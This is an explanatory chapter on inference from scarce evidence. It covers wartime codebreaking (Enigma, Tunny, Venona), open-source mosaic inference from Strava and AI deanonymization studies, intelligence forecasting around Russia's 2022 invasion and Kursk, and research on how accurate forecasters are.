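John Herivel predicted the fourth of these habits in early 1940 by imagining how an operator in a hurry would set up the machine. Codebreakers found no sign of it in the messages at first, but after the Germans stopped repeating the key, exploiting it became one of the main ways to break their traffic.

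Mavis Lever, who worked for Knox, noticed that one long message contained no Ls. In a 200-letter message, that would happen by chance about once in 2,500 times. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, and she realised that an operator told to send a dummy message had just kept pressing L. This gave her the full text of the message, which the codebreakers used to work out the wiring of a new rotor.

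The British also created cribs. The air force sometimes laid mines at a chosen spot so that the Germans would send a warning with a predictable map reference, much as the Americans had their base at Midway report a water shortage. MI5 kept using one double agent, Nathalie Sergueiew, largely because German intelligence repeated her long-winded reports on its own Enigma network, and the codebreakers already knew what those reports said.

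### The U-boat blackout

The German navy was more careful and disguised its message keys with codebooks. Turing worked out how the system worked, but the British couldn't read the navy's messages regularly without knowing what the books contained. In March 1941 a commando raid on Norway's Lofoten Islands captured the February settings from a German trawler. Turing's team used them to reconstruct the missing codebook tables within weeks, which at that stage required both the captured settings and mathematics.

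On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a fourth rotor, and Bletchley could not read their messages for ten months. The codebreakers had already worked out the new rotor's wiring, because operators had used it by mistake before the change. But they had very few good cribs, and their bombes would have taken 50 to 100 times as long as on a typical army or air force job.

At the end of October the British recovered a codebook for short weather reports from U-559, a sinking submarine. U-boats sent these reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the machine work like the old three-rotor model. The book therefore supplied cribs that existing bombes could test, and the codebreakers were reading messages regularly again in December. Much faster American bombes later made the work less dependent on such luck.

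### Tunny

Hitler and the German High Command increasingly encrypted their messages to army group commanders with a different machine, which Bletchley called Tunny, as Copeland explains in *Colossus*. Tunny used teleprinter code, in which each letter consists of five symbols, each a dot or a cross. It encrypted a message by adding a key letter to each letter, symbol by symbol. Two identical symbols gave a dot, and two different ones gave a cross.

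On 30 August 1941 an operator on the link between Vienna and Athens sent a message of about 4,000 letters twice, using the same settings. Adding the two ciphertexts cancelled the key. The spacing and punctuation differed between the two versions, so they drifted out of step, and codebreakers could test a word guessed in one against the other. If the operator had retyped the message exactly, the ciphertexts would have been identical and adding them would have revealed nothing. Tiltman, in *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, recalls that he took about ten days to recover both texts and, from them, 3,976 letters of key.

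Nobody at Bletchley had seen the machine that produced this key, and the research section made no progress for about four months. William Tutte, a young mathematician, then took up the problem. He describes in *FISH and I* how he wrote out the first of the key's five streams of dots and crosses in rows of 575 and looked for patterns that recurred in the same column. He had little faith in the idea but "thought it best to seem busy". He chose 575 because it is 23 × 25, and the letters that operators sent to identify their settings suggested wheels with 23 or 25 positions.

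The columns showed nothing unusual, but Tutte noticed many repeats along a diagonal, which meant that rows of 574 would fit better. Since 574 is 14 × 41, he tried rows of 41, and the pattern became clearer. The stream was the sum of the outputs of two wheels. One had 41 positions and moved at every letter, and the other had 43 and sometimes stood still. His colleagues joined in, and by January 1942 they had deduced all twelve wheels and how they moved, though they didn't see a Tunny machine until May 1945.

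This is the best historical example of inference from little evidence, but the evidence was unusually informative. The twelve wheels had 501 positions in total, and the Germans set each one to a dot or a cross. The recovered key contained nearly 20,000 dots and crosses, about 40 times the number of positions. No more of that key arrived during the four months without progress, so a better analyst could have solved the machine by the autumn. The key also came from a mechanism that followed fixed rules, and an analyst can't assume that a president deciding whether to invade does the same.

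Tutte thought the Germans would have got away with either repeating the message or choosing wheel patterns with too many runs of the same symbol, but not both. When the British recovered another 1,000 letters of key in early 1942, the Germans had corrected the patterns and Tutte's method failed, but Turing then found another method.

### Colossus

In late 1942 the Germans stopped sending the letters that identified the settings, so Tutte devised a statistical test. It compared a ciphertext with the known patterns of the first two wheels in all 1,271 possible positions. The two would agree in up to 55% of places at the right position and about 50% at a wrong one. In a 1,000-letter message, about one wrong position would reach 55% by chance. In a 4,000-letter message, few wrong positions would exceed 52%, so the right one would stand out.

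The test needed far too much counting to do by hand, so Post Office engineers built Colossus, the first large-scale electronic computer, which began work in February 1944. Michie and Good (2001) record in *General Report on Tunny* that in the summer of 1943, with early and unreliable machines, their section found the settings for two or three messages a week. In the last week of March 1945, with about ten Colossi and more than 300 staff, it found the settings of the first five wheels for 358 messages, and the codebreakers found the remaining settings for 151.

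### Venona

From 1943 to 1980, American codebreakers worked on Soviet messages in a project later named Venona. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a one-time pad, which would have given perfect secrecy if they had used each page only once. But some pages existed in duplicate, and Richard Hallock discovered the reuse while studying trade messages.

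If two clerks encipher the same opening phrase with copies of the same page, their messages will begin with the same five-digit groups. Two random groups have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching, so among the 50 million pairs in a file of 10,000 messages, about 500 would share their first group by chance. Hardly any would share their first two, so a few pairs that share both groups are enough to reveal a reused page, even while the messages remain unreadable.

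Linguists such as Meredith Gardner still had to reconstruct the codebook. The codebreakers eventually read about 3,000 messages, at least in part, and uncovered Soviet spies in the project that built the atomic bomb. Many of the messages were years old by then. Better analysts might have read them sooner, but they could not have read the messages enciphered with pages that were used only once.

### Whether the mistakes were necessary

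Modern researchers have tested this on Enigma by attacking messages without cribs. Even at ten million trials a second, Ostwald and Weierud's computer would need about 13 million years to try every plugboard, or about half a year for each of 27 million rotor settings. Their program instead uses "hillclimbing", which adds one cable at a time and keeps those that make the output look more like German. This works because a partly correct plugboard gives a partly correct text. With the right rotor setting and no cables, about 10% of the letters come out right.

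James Gillogly published the first attack of this kind in 1995. With ten cables, it succeeded only on a message of 1,463 letters, but the German army limited messages to 250. In 2005 Sullivan and Weierud, in *Breaking German Army Ciphers*, described an improved version that could read genuine wartime messages. They had broken the first in 2003, a 214-letter message from July 1941 in which an SS division complained that other units were occupying its quarters. By 2017 Ostwald and Weierud could break messages of 32 and 36 letters in two or three days on an ordinary PC. They consider messages shorter than about 20 letters, a length close to the theoretical limit, virtually unbreakable on their own.

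Most Enigma messages therefore contained enough information to determine their own settings, but Bletchley lacked the computing power and the methods to extract it. Analysts in 1940 needed the mistakes, but a much better analyst today wouldn't. However, the modern programs are given the rotor wiring, which Rejewski and others had to deduce or capture. They also use statistics on military German drawn from messages that researchers had already read.

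A good guess about a message, known as a crib, can still save a lot of computation. If the Germans had used 13 cables instead of ten, the bombe would have worked just as well, because its method didn't depend on the number of cables. The modern attack, which doesn't use a crib, would take about 30 times as long, and sometimes perhaps 300 times. Some messages that Bletchley could have read with a crib would therefore be very hard to read now without one.

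German cryptographers knew that Enigma machines without a plugboard were solvable in theory, but their answers to Allied questioning after the war suggested they had thought the plugboard version was secure. The British took care not to alert their enemies to the codebreaking. Before attacking an Italian warship they had located from decrypted messages, for example, they sent a reconnaissance aircraft so that the Italians would think it had found the ship. As long as the Germans trusted Enigma, they had little reason to ban stock phrases or stop repeating messages in weaker ciphers, though both would have taken little effort.

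## Piecing together open sources: from Strava maps to Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Analysts can sometimes uncover a secret by combining facts that nobody tried to hide, each of them harmless alone. This is called mosaic inference.

Suppose an officer who commands a secret unit posts anonymously on a running forum, and the analyst knows only that he lives in a city of a million people. His posts reveal that he lives in a district with 1% of the city's population, keeps greyhounds and sings in a choir. If 1% of people there keep greyhounds, 1% sing in a choir, and these details are independent, the district narrows the candidates to 10,000, the greyhounds to 100 and the choir to one. Each detail supplies about 6.6 bits of information, so together they supply the roughly 20 bits needed to single out one person in a million.

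The officer fits all three details, and on average one other person will fit them by chance. An analyst who picked at random from everyone who fit would therefore be right about 63% of the time. A fourth detail that applied to 1% of people would raise that to more than 99%. Details that tend to go together, such as a district and its local choir, would help less.

Real people are about this easy to single out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an early finding that postcode, date of birth and gender are enough to identify 87% of Americans. It also cites a study which found that knowing where someone was at four points in time is enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

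### Strava

Runners and cyclists use the app Strava to record their routes. In November 2017 the company published a heatmap, a world map on which busier routes glowed more brightly. It combined one billion activities by 27 million users, according to Running Shoes Guru (2018), without naming the users. The following January, Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, noticed that the map outlined American bases in war zones.

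The bases stood out on Strava's map because hardly anyone in a war zone except soldiers and aid workers wore an expensive fitness tracker. A bright loop in an empty area therefore probably meant a base. In Europe and North America, so many people record their exercise that the map is hard to read (Fortune, 2018).

Satellite photographs already showed most of the sites, but Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) points out that the heatmap also showed human activity, down to a single soldier's patrol route. FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map* quotes a Guardian report of a base that was missing from commercial satellite maps but had its internal layout clearly visible on Strava. WIRED thought the larger danger was that someone could track individuals. One researcher claimed to have tracked a French soldier from a posting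 abroad to his home.

In 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde used Strava to look for the bodyguards of world leaders. It found about 150 users who had exercised near the US Secret Service's training centre, and the recorded movements of more than 20 of them matched presidents' official visits, according to nss magazine. If an ordinary runner had a 1 in 50 chance of being in the right city on the day of each visit, the chance of matching three visits would be 1 in 125,000. Even among 150 users, coincidence would be very unlikely to produce one such profile.

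Computing's *World leaders’ locations exposed through Strava running app* reports that the journalists identified 26 American, 12 French and six Russian guards. President Emmanuel Macron had published nothing himself, but the journalists used a few of his guards' jogging routes to work out that he had spent a weekend in 2021 in the Normandy resort of Honfleur. Fortune (2024) notes that the trip was private and did not appear on his official agenda.

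### What AI systems can identify

AI systems can now do some of this work automatically. A model can combine clues about where someone took a photograph, such as road markings, styles of signage and vegetation. *Where on Earth?* (2025) uses these kinds of feature in its test. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model located privacy-sensitive photographs much more accurately than people without special training.

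A model's ability to infer where a photograph was taken is difficult to test fairly. Recognising the Eiffel Tower takes little inference, so *Not Where You Think* (2026) built a test from 525 ordinary scenes with nothing resembling a landmark. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that "photographer leakage" can reverse the ranking of such systems, which suggests that some of them partly recognise the photographer rather than the place.

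Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI models could identify the owners of anonymous accounts, using accounts whose owners they could verify and removing names and links. In other tests, they split one person's posts into two accounts and had the models match them.

| Task | Accounts tested | Correctly matched | Share of guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person behind a Hacker News account, using web search | 338 | 67% | 90% |
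| Match a LinkedIn profile to one of 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match a person's Reddit posts to their posts at least a year later, among 10,000 candidates | 5,000 | about 33% | 99% |
| Match a person's film reviews in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An older statistical method scored 0.1% on the LinkedIn task. In the film-review task, people were easier to match when their two sets of reviews had more films in common. When Lermen and colleagues accepted guesses that were 90% reliable, the model matched 3.1% of people with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

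These figures probably overstate how many careful people a government could identify. Someone who links a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn page isn't hiding, and may reveal more in other posts too. Every person in the LinkedIn test also had a matching account among the candidates. If the model correctly matched 45% of people and 99% of its guesses were right, it would make about five wrong guesses per 1,000 people. If only 10 of those 1,000 had an account to find, and the model still made five wrong guesses, it would find four or five of the 10 and about half its guesses would be wrong.

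Lermen and colleagues don't think the models notice anything that a skilled investigator would miss, but the models are cheaper. Searching for one person's identity cost between $1 and $4, so an intelligence service could examine thousands of accounts that no human investigator would have had time for. This would improve inference from existing evidence through more labour rather than deeper insight.

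### The Russian build-up

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 tested mosaic inference on a much larger question. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026) reprints journalist Shaun Walker's account of the intelligence about the invasion, based on interviews with more than 100 insiders.

Russian troops had first gathered near Ukraine in spring 2021, supposedly for exercises. American intelligence suggested that President Vladimir Putin might use a speech on 21 April to justify military action, so President Joe Biden called him and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and the next day Russia announced the end of the exercises. A new build-up began in September.

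Anyone could follow much of Russia's buildup before the invasion. Commercial satellite photographs showed troops and vehicles moving into camps near the border. Russians posted videos of trains carrying tanks, and the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators, traced some of the trains by looking up wagon numbers in railway databases. In the early hours of 24 February, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod to the border. A column of military vehicles was probably holding up civilian drivers, whose phones were sending their speed to Google.

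These sources were good evidence that Russia was able to attack, but much weaker evidence that it would, because a bluffing government would have wanted satellites to photograph its troops.

Secret sources revealed preparations that Russia wouldn't have needed for a bluff. By January 2022 the United States had learned that Russia planned to invade from several directions, including Belarus, and to land airborne troops at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv. It also learned of a plan to assassinate President Volodymyr Zelensky and of lists of Ukrainians to intern or execute. A threat works only if the other side sees it, so hidden plans for running Ukraine after a conquest were hard to explain as part of a bluff.

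Suppose an analyst who had seen only the troops gave an invasion a 20% chance. Suppose also that Russia would secretly plan an occupation 60% of the time if it meant to invade, and 10% of the time if it was bluffing, because military staffs plan for many contingencies. Discovering such a plan would then have a likelihood ratio of 6 and raise the probability of an invasion to 60%.

Even with secret sources, analysts had to fit pieces together. Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence, said nobody simply found the war plan. People who saw the material told Walker that much of it came from satellites and intercepted communications, and two of them pointed to the department of Russia's general staff that drafts war plans. Other intercepted military messages never mentioned an invasion, but some involved actions that would make little sense without one.

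They lacked solid evidence in December that Putin had decided to invade. The CIA never established when he made the decision, though some of its analysts later settled on the first half of 2020. The Intercept (2022) noted that officials refused to say what evidence they had about his decision, so outsiders can't easily judge how good it was. If Putin was still undecided in December, part of the question was a mystery, and a forecast of 60% or 70% might have been the best anyone could offer.

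### Why the allies disagreed

The Americans and British shared much of this intelligence, but French, German and Ukrainian officials mostly still expected a bluff or a limited attack in eastern Ukraine. France's ambassador in Kyiv, Étienne de Poncins, said his country had the same information about the troops but judged Putin's thinking differently.

The doubters had a serious argument that an invasion would probably fail. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. This was much too low, but even 10% was 4 million people, and European analysts thought Russia's army was far too small to control a country with that much resistance. They therefore expected a rational leader not to invade.

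They were right that the invasion would be difficult, but the forecast depended on whether Putin knew that. Poland's foreign intelligence chief, Piotr Krawczyk, said his service had assumed that Russia's spy agencies would tell Putin that Ukrainians wouldn't welcome his troops. Suppose Putin had a 70% chance of invading if he expected an easy victory and a 5% chance if he expected a hard war. An analyst who was 90% sure that Putin knew the truth would put the chance of invasion at about 12%, while one who was 90% sure that he had been misled would put it at about 64%.

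Iraq gave the allies another reason for doubt. The Americans often hid the origin of their most sensitive reports to protect their sources, and one European foreign minister recalled having believed them in 2003. Suppose an ally thought there was a one in three chance that Washington would report Russian occupation plans even if none existed. The likelihood ratio of the American report then falls from 6 to about 1.8, and the same analyst who started at 20% reaches only 31%. The allies could have asked for more corroboration, and Poland did change its mind in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about the troops in Belarus.

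Zelensky had different reasons. He feared that talk of war would cause a panic and wreck the economy, and suspected that Putin wanted this. French and German officials were telling him to ignore the Americans. His chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, believed that Russia preferred deniable operations and spoke often to Dmitry Kozak, Putin's deputy chief of staff. But Putin had hidden his plans from Kozak too, so any reassurance from Kozak was probably sincere but very weak evidence of what Putin intended.

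In the second week of February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a report from a Chechen commander in Belarus that his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelensky saw the evidence but remained unconvinced. He refused to declare martial law until the invasion had begun, so the army's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, could not legally move his forces into position before then. The German spy chief, Bruno Kahl, flew into Kyiv the evening before the attack and had to leave by road, with Polish help, after it started.

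A better analyst with the same intelligence as the French or Germans could probably have put the chance of a full invasion near 50% by late January. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, didn't think any of the withheld intelligence would have changed the Europeans' minds. He may have underestimated how much weaker a report is as evidence when its reader can't check its source, but the allies' main mistake was in what they inferred from the evidence they had.

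### Right about the invasion, wrong about the army

The Americans and British then made the opposite error. They expected Russia to take Kyiv within weeks and planned to support a partisan movement against the occupiers. When Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in November 2021, it turned him down. He compared this to refusing expensive medicine to a neighbour with three days to live.

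A former senior intelligence official told The Intercept (2022) that the CIA "got it completely wrong". The agency pulled secret personnel out of Ukraine and then sent them back when Russia failed to win quickly, but one official said the withdrawal was only partial.

Capability is supposed to be easier to judge than intention, and analysts did count Russia's tanks fairly well. But whether those tanks would reach Kyiv depended on fuel, training, leadership and how hard the Ukrainians would fight. To judge how Russian forces would perform, the Americans relied too heavily on Russia's own reports. An American official told Walker that the Russian system encourages officers to make things sound better than they are, and that the United States had no Russian general on its payroll to tell it so.

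The secrecy that hid Putin's plan also made the plan worse, because few people who understood Ukraine had a chance to criticise it. The Russians expected to control most of the country within days, so they left its power and mobile networks largely intact, and the Ukrainians used those networks to coordinate their defence. Few Western analysts had expected this mistake. The military analyst Michael Kofman attributes about half of the forecasting error to misjudging the two armies, and the other half to Russia fighting in a way few had anticipated.

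Polish intelligence had some of the missing evidence. It had seen that the troops in Belarus were mostly new recruits who lacked ammunition, fuel and training. It concluded that they were a distraction, reasoning that nobody would send such troops to take a capital. The Americans knew that Putin did mean to take Kyiv. An analyst who accepted both the Polish account of the troops and the American account of Putin's aim could have forecast an invasion that went badly. Few people seem to have done so, perhaps because they naturally assumed that a government preparing to attack had checked that it could win.

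One outcome can't prove that the forecasts of a quick victory were unreasonable. Ukraine only narrowly succeeded at Hostomel, and Zelensky could have fled or died. A 50% chance that Kyiv would fall might have been a fair estimate. But a 50% chance would have been a much better argument for sending weapons than near certainty of defeat.

### Surprise under wide observation

Ukrainian troops achieved almost total surprise when they crossed into Russia's Kursk region on 6 August 2024, according to *Ukraine's Kursk offensive proves surprise is still possible in modern war* (Bielieskov, 2024). By then drones and satellites were watching the front in Ukraine so closely that many writers called the battlefield transparent. The Lowy Institute's *The Battle of Kursk 2024* (2024) called the offensive probably the biggest advance by either side since late 2022.

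Janes, a defence publisher, asked whether the Russians had failed to see the Ukrainian troops gathering or had seen them and assumed that they couldn't be there to invade. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. Euromaidan Press' *Russian authorities failed to act on warnings before Ukrainian attack, documents show* reports that seized Russian documents indicate officials had known for months that Ukraine might attack. In New Lines Magazine's *How Ukraine Caught Putin’s Forces Off Guard in Kursk*, a person close to the Kremlin said that Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, dismissed warnings roughly two weeks before the attack. The US Army's training command (TRADOC, 2024) thinks that Russian leaders left the border thinly defended because they trusted nuclear weapons to deter an invasion.

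Ukraine's secrecy helped, but the Kursk incursion is better evidence that commanders ignore warnings than that armies can hide from modern sensors. Better analysis would have helped Russia only if it had convinced Gerasimov.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers on 1 June 2025 depended much more on concealment. Ukraine's security service hid small drones in cargo trucks, which drivers took close to airbases deep inside Russia. The operation used 117 drones, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that Ukraine targeted five bases and hit four.

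Even satellite photos of every one of those trucks would not have helped a Russian analyst, because from above the trucks looked like all the others. Suppose 100,000 trucks passed near the bases in a month and five carried drones. If roadside scanners caught all five and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, guards would have to search about 1,000 trucks that carried no drones. That might be worth doing to protect a fleet of strategic bombers, but someone would first have to foresee the danger and pay for the scanners.

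Open sources were much more useful after the attack. Ukraine claimed to have damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. Satellite photographs confirmed 15 destroyed, and drone footage showed up to 23 hit, according to The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*. The bombers had been parked in the open, so wide observation helped Ukraine choose targets, though it didn't help Russia foresee the attack.

Observation also does little to help a leader who is sure of the answer. Brenner gives the 2026 example of President Trump, who was certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

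### Whether AI will favour finding or hiding

Some strategists expect AI to leave armies with nowhere to hide. Cheap satellites and drones already give many countries a view of the battlefield that only the United States used to have, and the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* predicts that surprise will become increasingly difficult. AI can search far more images than human analysts can. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which requires that neither side can locate all of the other's missile launchers and submarines.

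RAND reached nearly the opposite conclusion in January 2026. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, RAND expects armies to build "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception. Such a system could direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite is overhead and reveal some real units to add to the confusion. Unlike the talented amateurs who planned Mincemeat, it could run deceptions continuously.

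An army with ten missile launchers might set out 90 decoys. If the opponent's AI flags 90% of the launchers and 10% of the decoys, it will flag nine of each, so half its targets will be fake. If a better AI flags 99% of the launchers and 1% of the decoys, more than nine in ten of its targets will be real. The army can respond by making its real launchers look like decoys. If nothing distinguishes them, every likelihood ratio is 1 and even a perfect analyst will pick a real launcher only one time in ten. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal suggested a version of this in War on the Rocks in 2019, in which an army adds the telltale flaws of computer-made fakes to its genuine radio traffic.

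RAND also points out that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. But computers often find good answers to ordinary cases of NP-hard problems, so this is a weaker reason to expect hiding to work than the lack of evidence to tell launchers from decoys, which more computing can't remove.

But as Jones's lemma implies, decoys are harder to perfect when the other side has several kinds of sensor. A painted balloon may fool a camera, but to fool a radar, a heat sensor and a microphone as well, it would also have to imitate the target's radar reflection, heat and sound. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expect new technology to help with both tracking and deception.

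Whether inference is good enough depends on the task as much as the technology. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts stress that a country planning to disarm a nuclear rival must find every submarine at the same time. If it had a 95% chance of locating each of ten submarines, independently, it would have only a 60% chance of locating all ten. To have a 95% chance of locating all ten, it would need a 99.5% chance for each. A country trying to notice an invasion has an easier job, since it can miss most of the tanks and still see that an army is gathering.

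Both sides are already adapting. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Russian trucks in Ukraine had stripes meant to confuse machine vision. An AI trained without images of striped trucks may not recognise one. The stripes should lose their value once developers add such images to the training data, but Russia can then change the pattern. Defense One (2025) reports that Chinese drone pilots have practised telling real targets from decoys since at least 2023.

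Fakes may also make spies more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that as AI spreads fabricated material, agencies will rely more on human sources whose reliability they have tested over time. A mechanic who services the launchers could tell an analyst which ones are real.

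## Measured accuracy of human analysts and of methods meant to improve them

Famous surprises and deceptions show how badly analysts can go wrong, but not how often. To find out, researchers collect large numbers of forecasts and score every one against the outcome, including those about places where nothing happened.

### How researchers score forecasts

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is how well they separate events that happen from events that don't.

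The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three analysts forecast attacks on ten borders, and two of the borders are attacked.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
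| First | 20% for all ten borders | 0.160 |
| Second | 50% for four borders, including the two attacked, and 0% for the rest | 0.100 |
| Third | 10% for the same four borders, and 0% for the rest | 0.164 |

The first analyst knows only the base rate, and so is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one border from another. The second is just as well calibrated and can also tell which borders are more dangerous. The third sorts the borders exactly as the second does, but underestimates the danger so badly that the score is slightly worse than the first analyst's. Anyone who noticed the third analyst's habit could correct it by reading every 10% as 50%, but no correction of this kind would help the first analyst.

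### Canadian intelligence forecasts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa, written between 2005 and 2011 by the 15 analysts of a Canadian government unit. One forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit's analytic team judged what had happened.

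The analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Quoting the base rate every time would have scored 0.24. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, though those experts answered different questions. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94, which means that for a random pair of one event that happened and one that didn't, there was about a 94% chance that the analysts had given the higher probability to the one that happened.

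The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. When they said 75%, they should usually have said closer to 90%. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with a formula that raises the odds of each forecast to the power 2.2. A forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes odds of about 11 to 1, or 92%. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes chose the power that worked best on these same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own analysts' record.

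The correction is also risky when forecasts are used for warning. A simpler version, which uses only the unit's original scale, changes a forecast of 10% to 0%. That improves average accuracy, but it would have reduced a 10% forecast of a raid on Pearl Harbor to zero, when a 10% chance was high enough to justify precautions.

Easy questions may have raised the analysts' scores, but the area under the ROC curve was still high, at 0.91, for the forecasts that experts rated as harder, compared with 0.97 for the easier ones. Nobody else answered the same questions, so the study can't show how much better the analysts were than a well-informed newspaper reader. Many of the forecasts may also have predicted no change, which is usually a safe prediction.

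Mandel and Barnes also left out about 16% of forecasts because they used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to turn into numbers, and about 20% of the rest because they had no clear outcome. Treating the vague forecasts as 50% raises the Brier score to 0.097, and giving the unclear outcomes partial credit raises it to 0.090, but both scores are still good.

A larger sample gave similar results. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, this time by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. They again found good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. Easy questions don't seem to explain the results, because the most important judgments in the reports were as accurate as the rest, and discrimination was worse among forecasts that analysts were nearly certain about.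 But the other 44% of the forecasts were too vague to score, which is a serious weakness in reports meant to help governments decide.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament among five university teams. The questions had definite answers and deadlines, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on 31 January 2012. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after two years.

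The project's forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of them who had made at least 30 predictions, using 199 questions from the first two years. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, they averaged 0.30, while spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. (This version of the Brier score adds up the errors for every possible answer, so for yes-or-no questions it is twice the one used for the Canadian forecasts.)

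Some forecasters were consistently better than others. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the two groups remained more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. If success had been mostly luck, the gap would have closed. The better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, though no single test predicted accuracy well.

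The project also randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in online teams. The training taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for common biases. It took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Teamwork helped more, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes an average advantage of 23% for teams over individuals. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and that training and teamwork together reduced this to 1.

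Selection had the largest effect. Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports average Brier scores of 0.189 for untrained people working alone, 0.136 for trained people in teams and 0.093 for superforecasters, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters' advantage came from both their own ability and having very good teammates.

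This is the best evidence that some people can draw much more than others from public information, though not all of the difference was due to inference. More accurate forecasters also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often, so they had probably read more of the news.

### Whether volunteers beat analysts with secrets

The Washington Times (2014) reported that the project's best forecasters were 30% more accurate than people with classified information. If that were true of individual forecasters and analysts, it would suggest that secret evidence helped surprisingly little, or that analysts used it badly.

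The comparison of intelligence analysts with the Good Judgment Project's volunteers was a comparison of two ways of combining forecasts. The analysts traded on a classified prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. The project averaged its volunteers' forecasts, with more weight on people with better records, and then moved the result further from 50%. Over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method scored about 35% better than the analysts' market.

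*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls the popular version of the claim a misconception and attributes part of the gap to the project's better method of combining forecasts. The project also ran a prediction market, which did only slightly better than the analysts' market. Combining the analysts' forecasts in the same way as the project's might have closed much of the gap. Nobody has published a comparison of individual superforecasters with individual analysts on these questions.

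Even so, access to secrets didn't give the analysts' market a visible advantage over volunteers who read the news, perhaps because few of the questions depended on secrets. Classified files wouldn't have helped much in predicting a credit rating, for example.

The analysts' market may not represent ordinary intelligence reports either. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, re-examined a comparison between the two. Five analysts had read the reports and estimated the probability each one implied. These estimates had a Brier score of 0.252, worse than the market's 0.188. But the analysts had first written down their own forecasts, which scored 0.194, and their estimates closely followed those forecasts. The poor score may therefore reflect the difficulty of guessing what a vague report meant, and it is still unclear whether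 the market was more accurate.

### Numbers and words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy such wording loses, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range that a verbal phrase might cover, then scored it again. Rounding to two levels, more likely than not and less likely than not, made Brier scores 31% worse on average. Rounding to three, such as low, moderate and high confidence, made them 12% worse. With the seven phrases that US agencies now recommend, scores were only 0.7% worse, though superforecasters' scores were 6% worse.

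Superforecasters lose more accuracy when their forecasts are rounded because they are often right to be nearly certain. If forecasts are rounded to the midpoints of three equal ranges, a forecast of 1% becomes about 17%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.0001 to 0.028.

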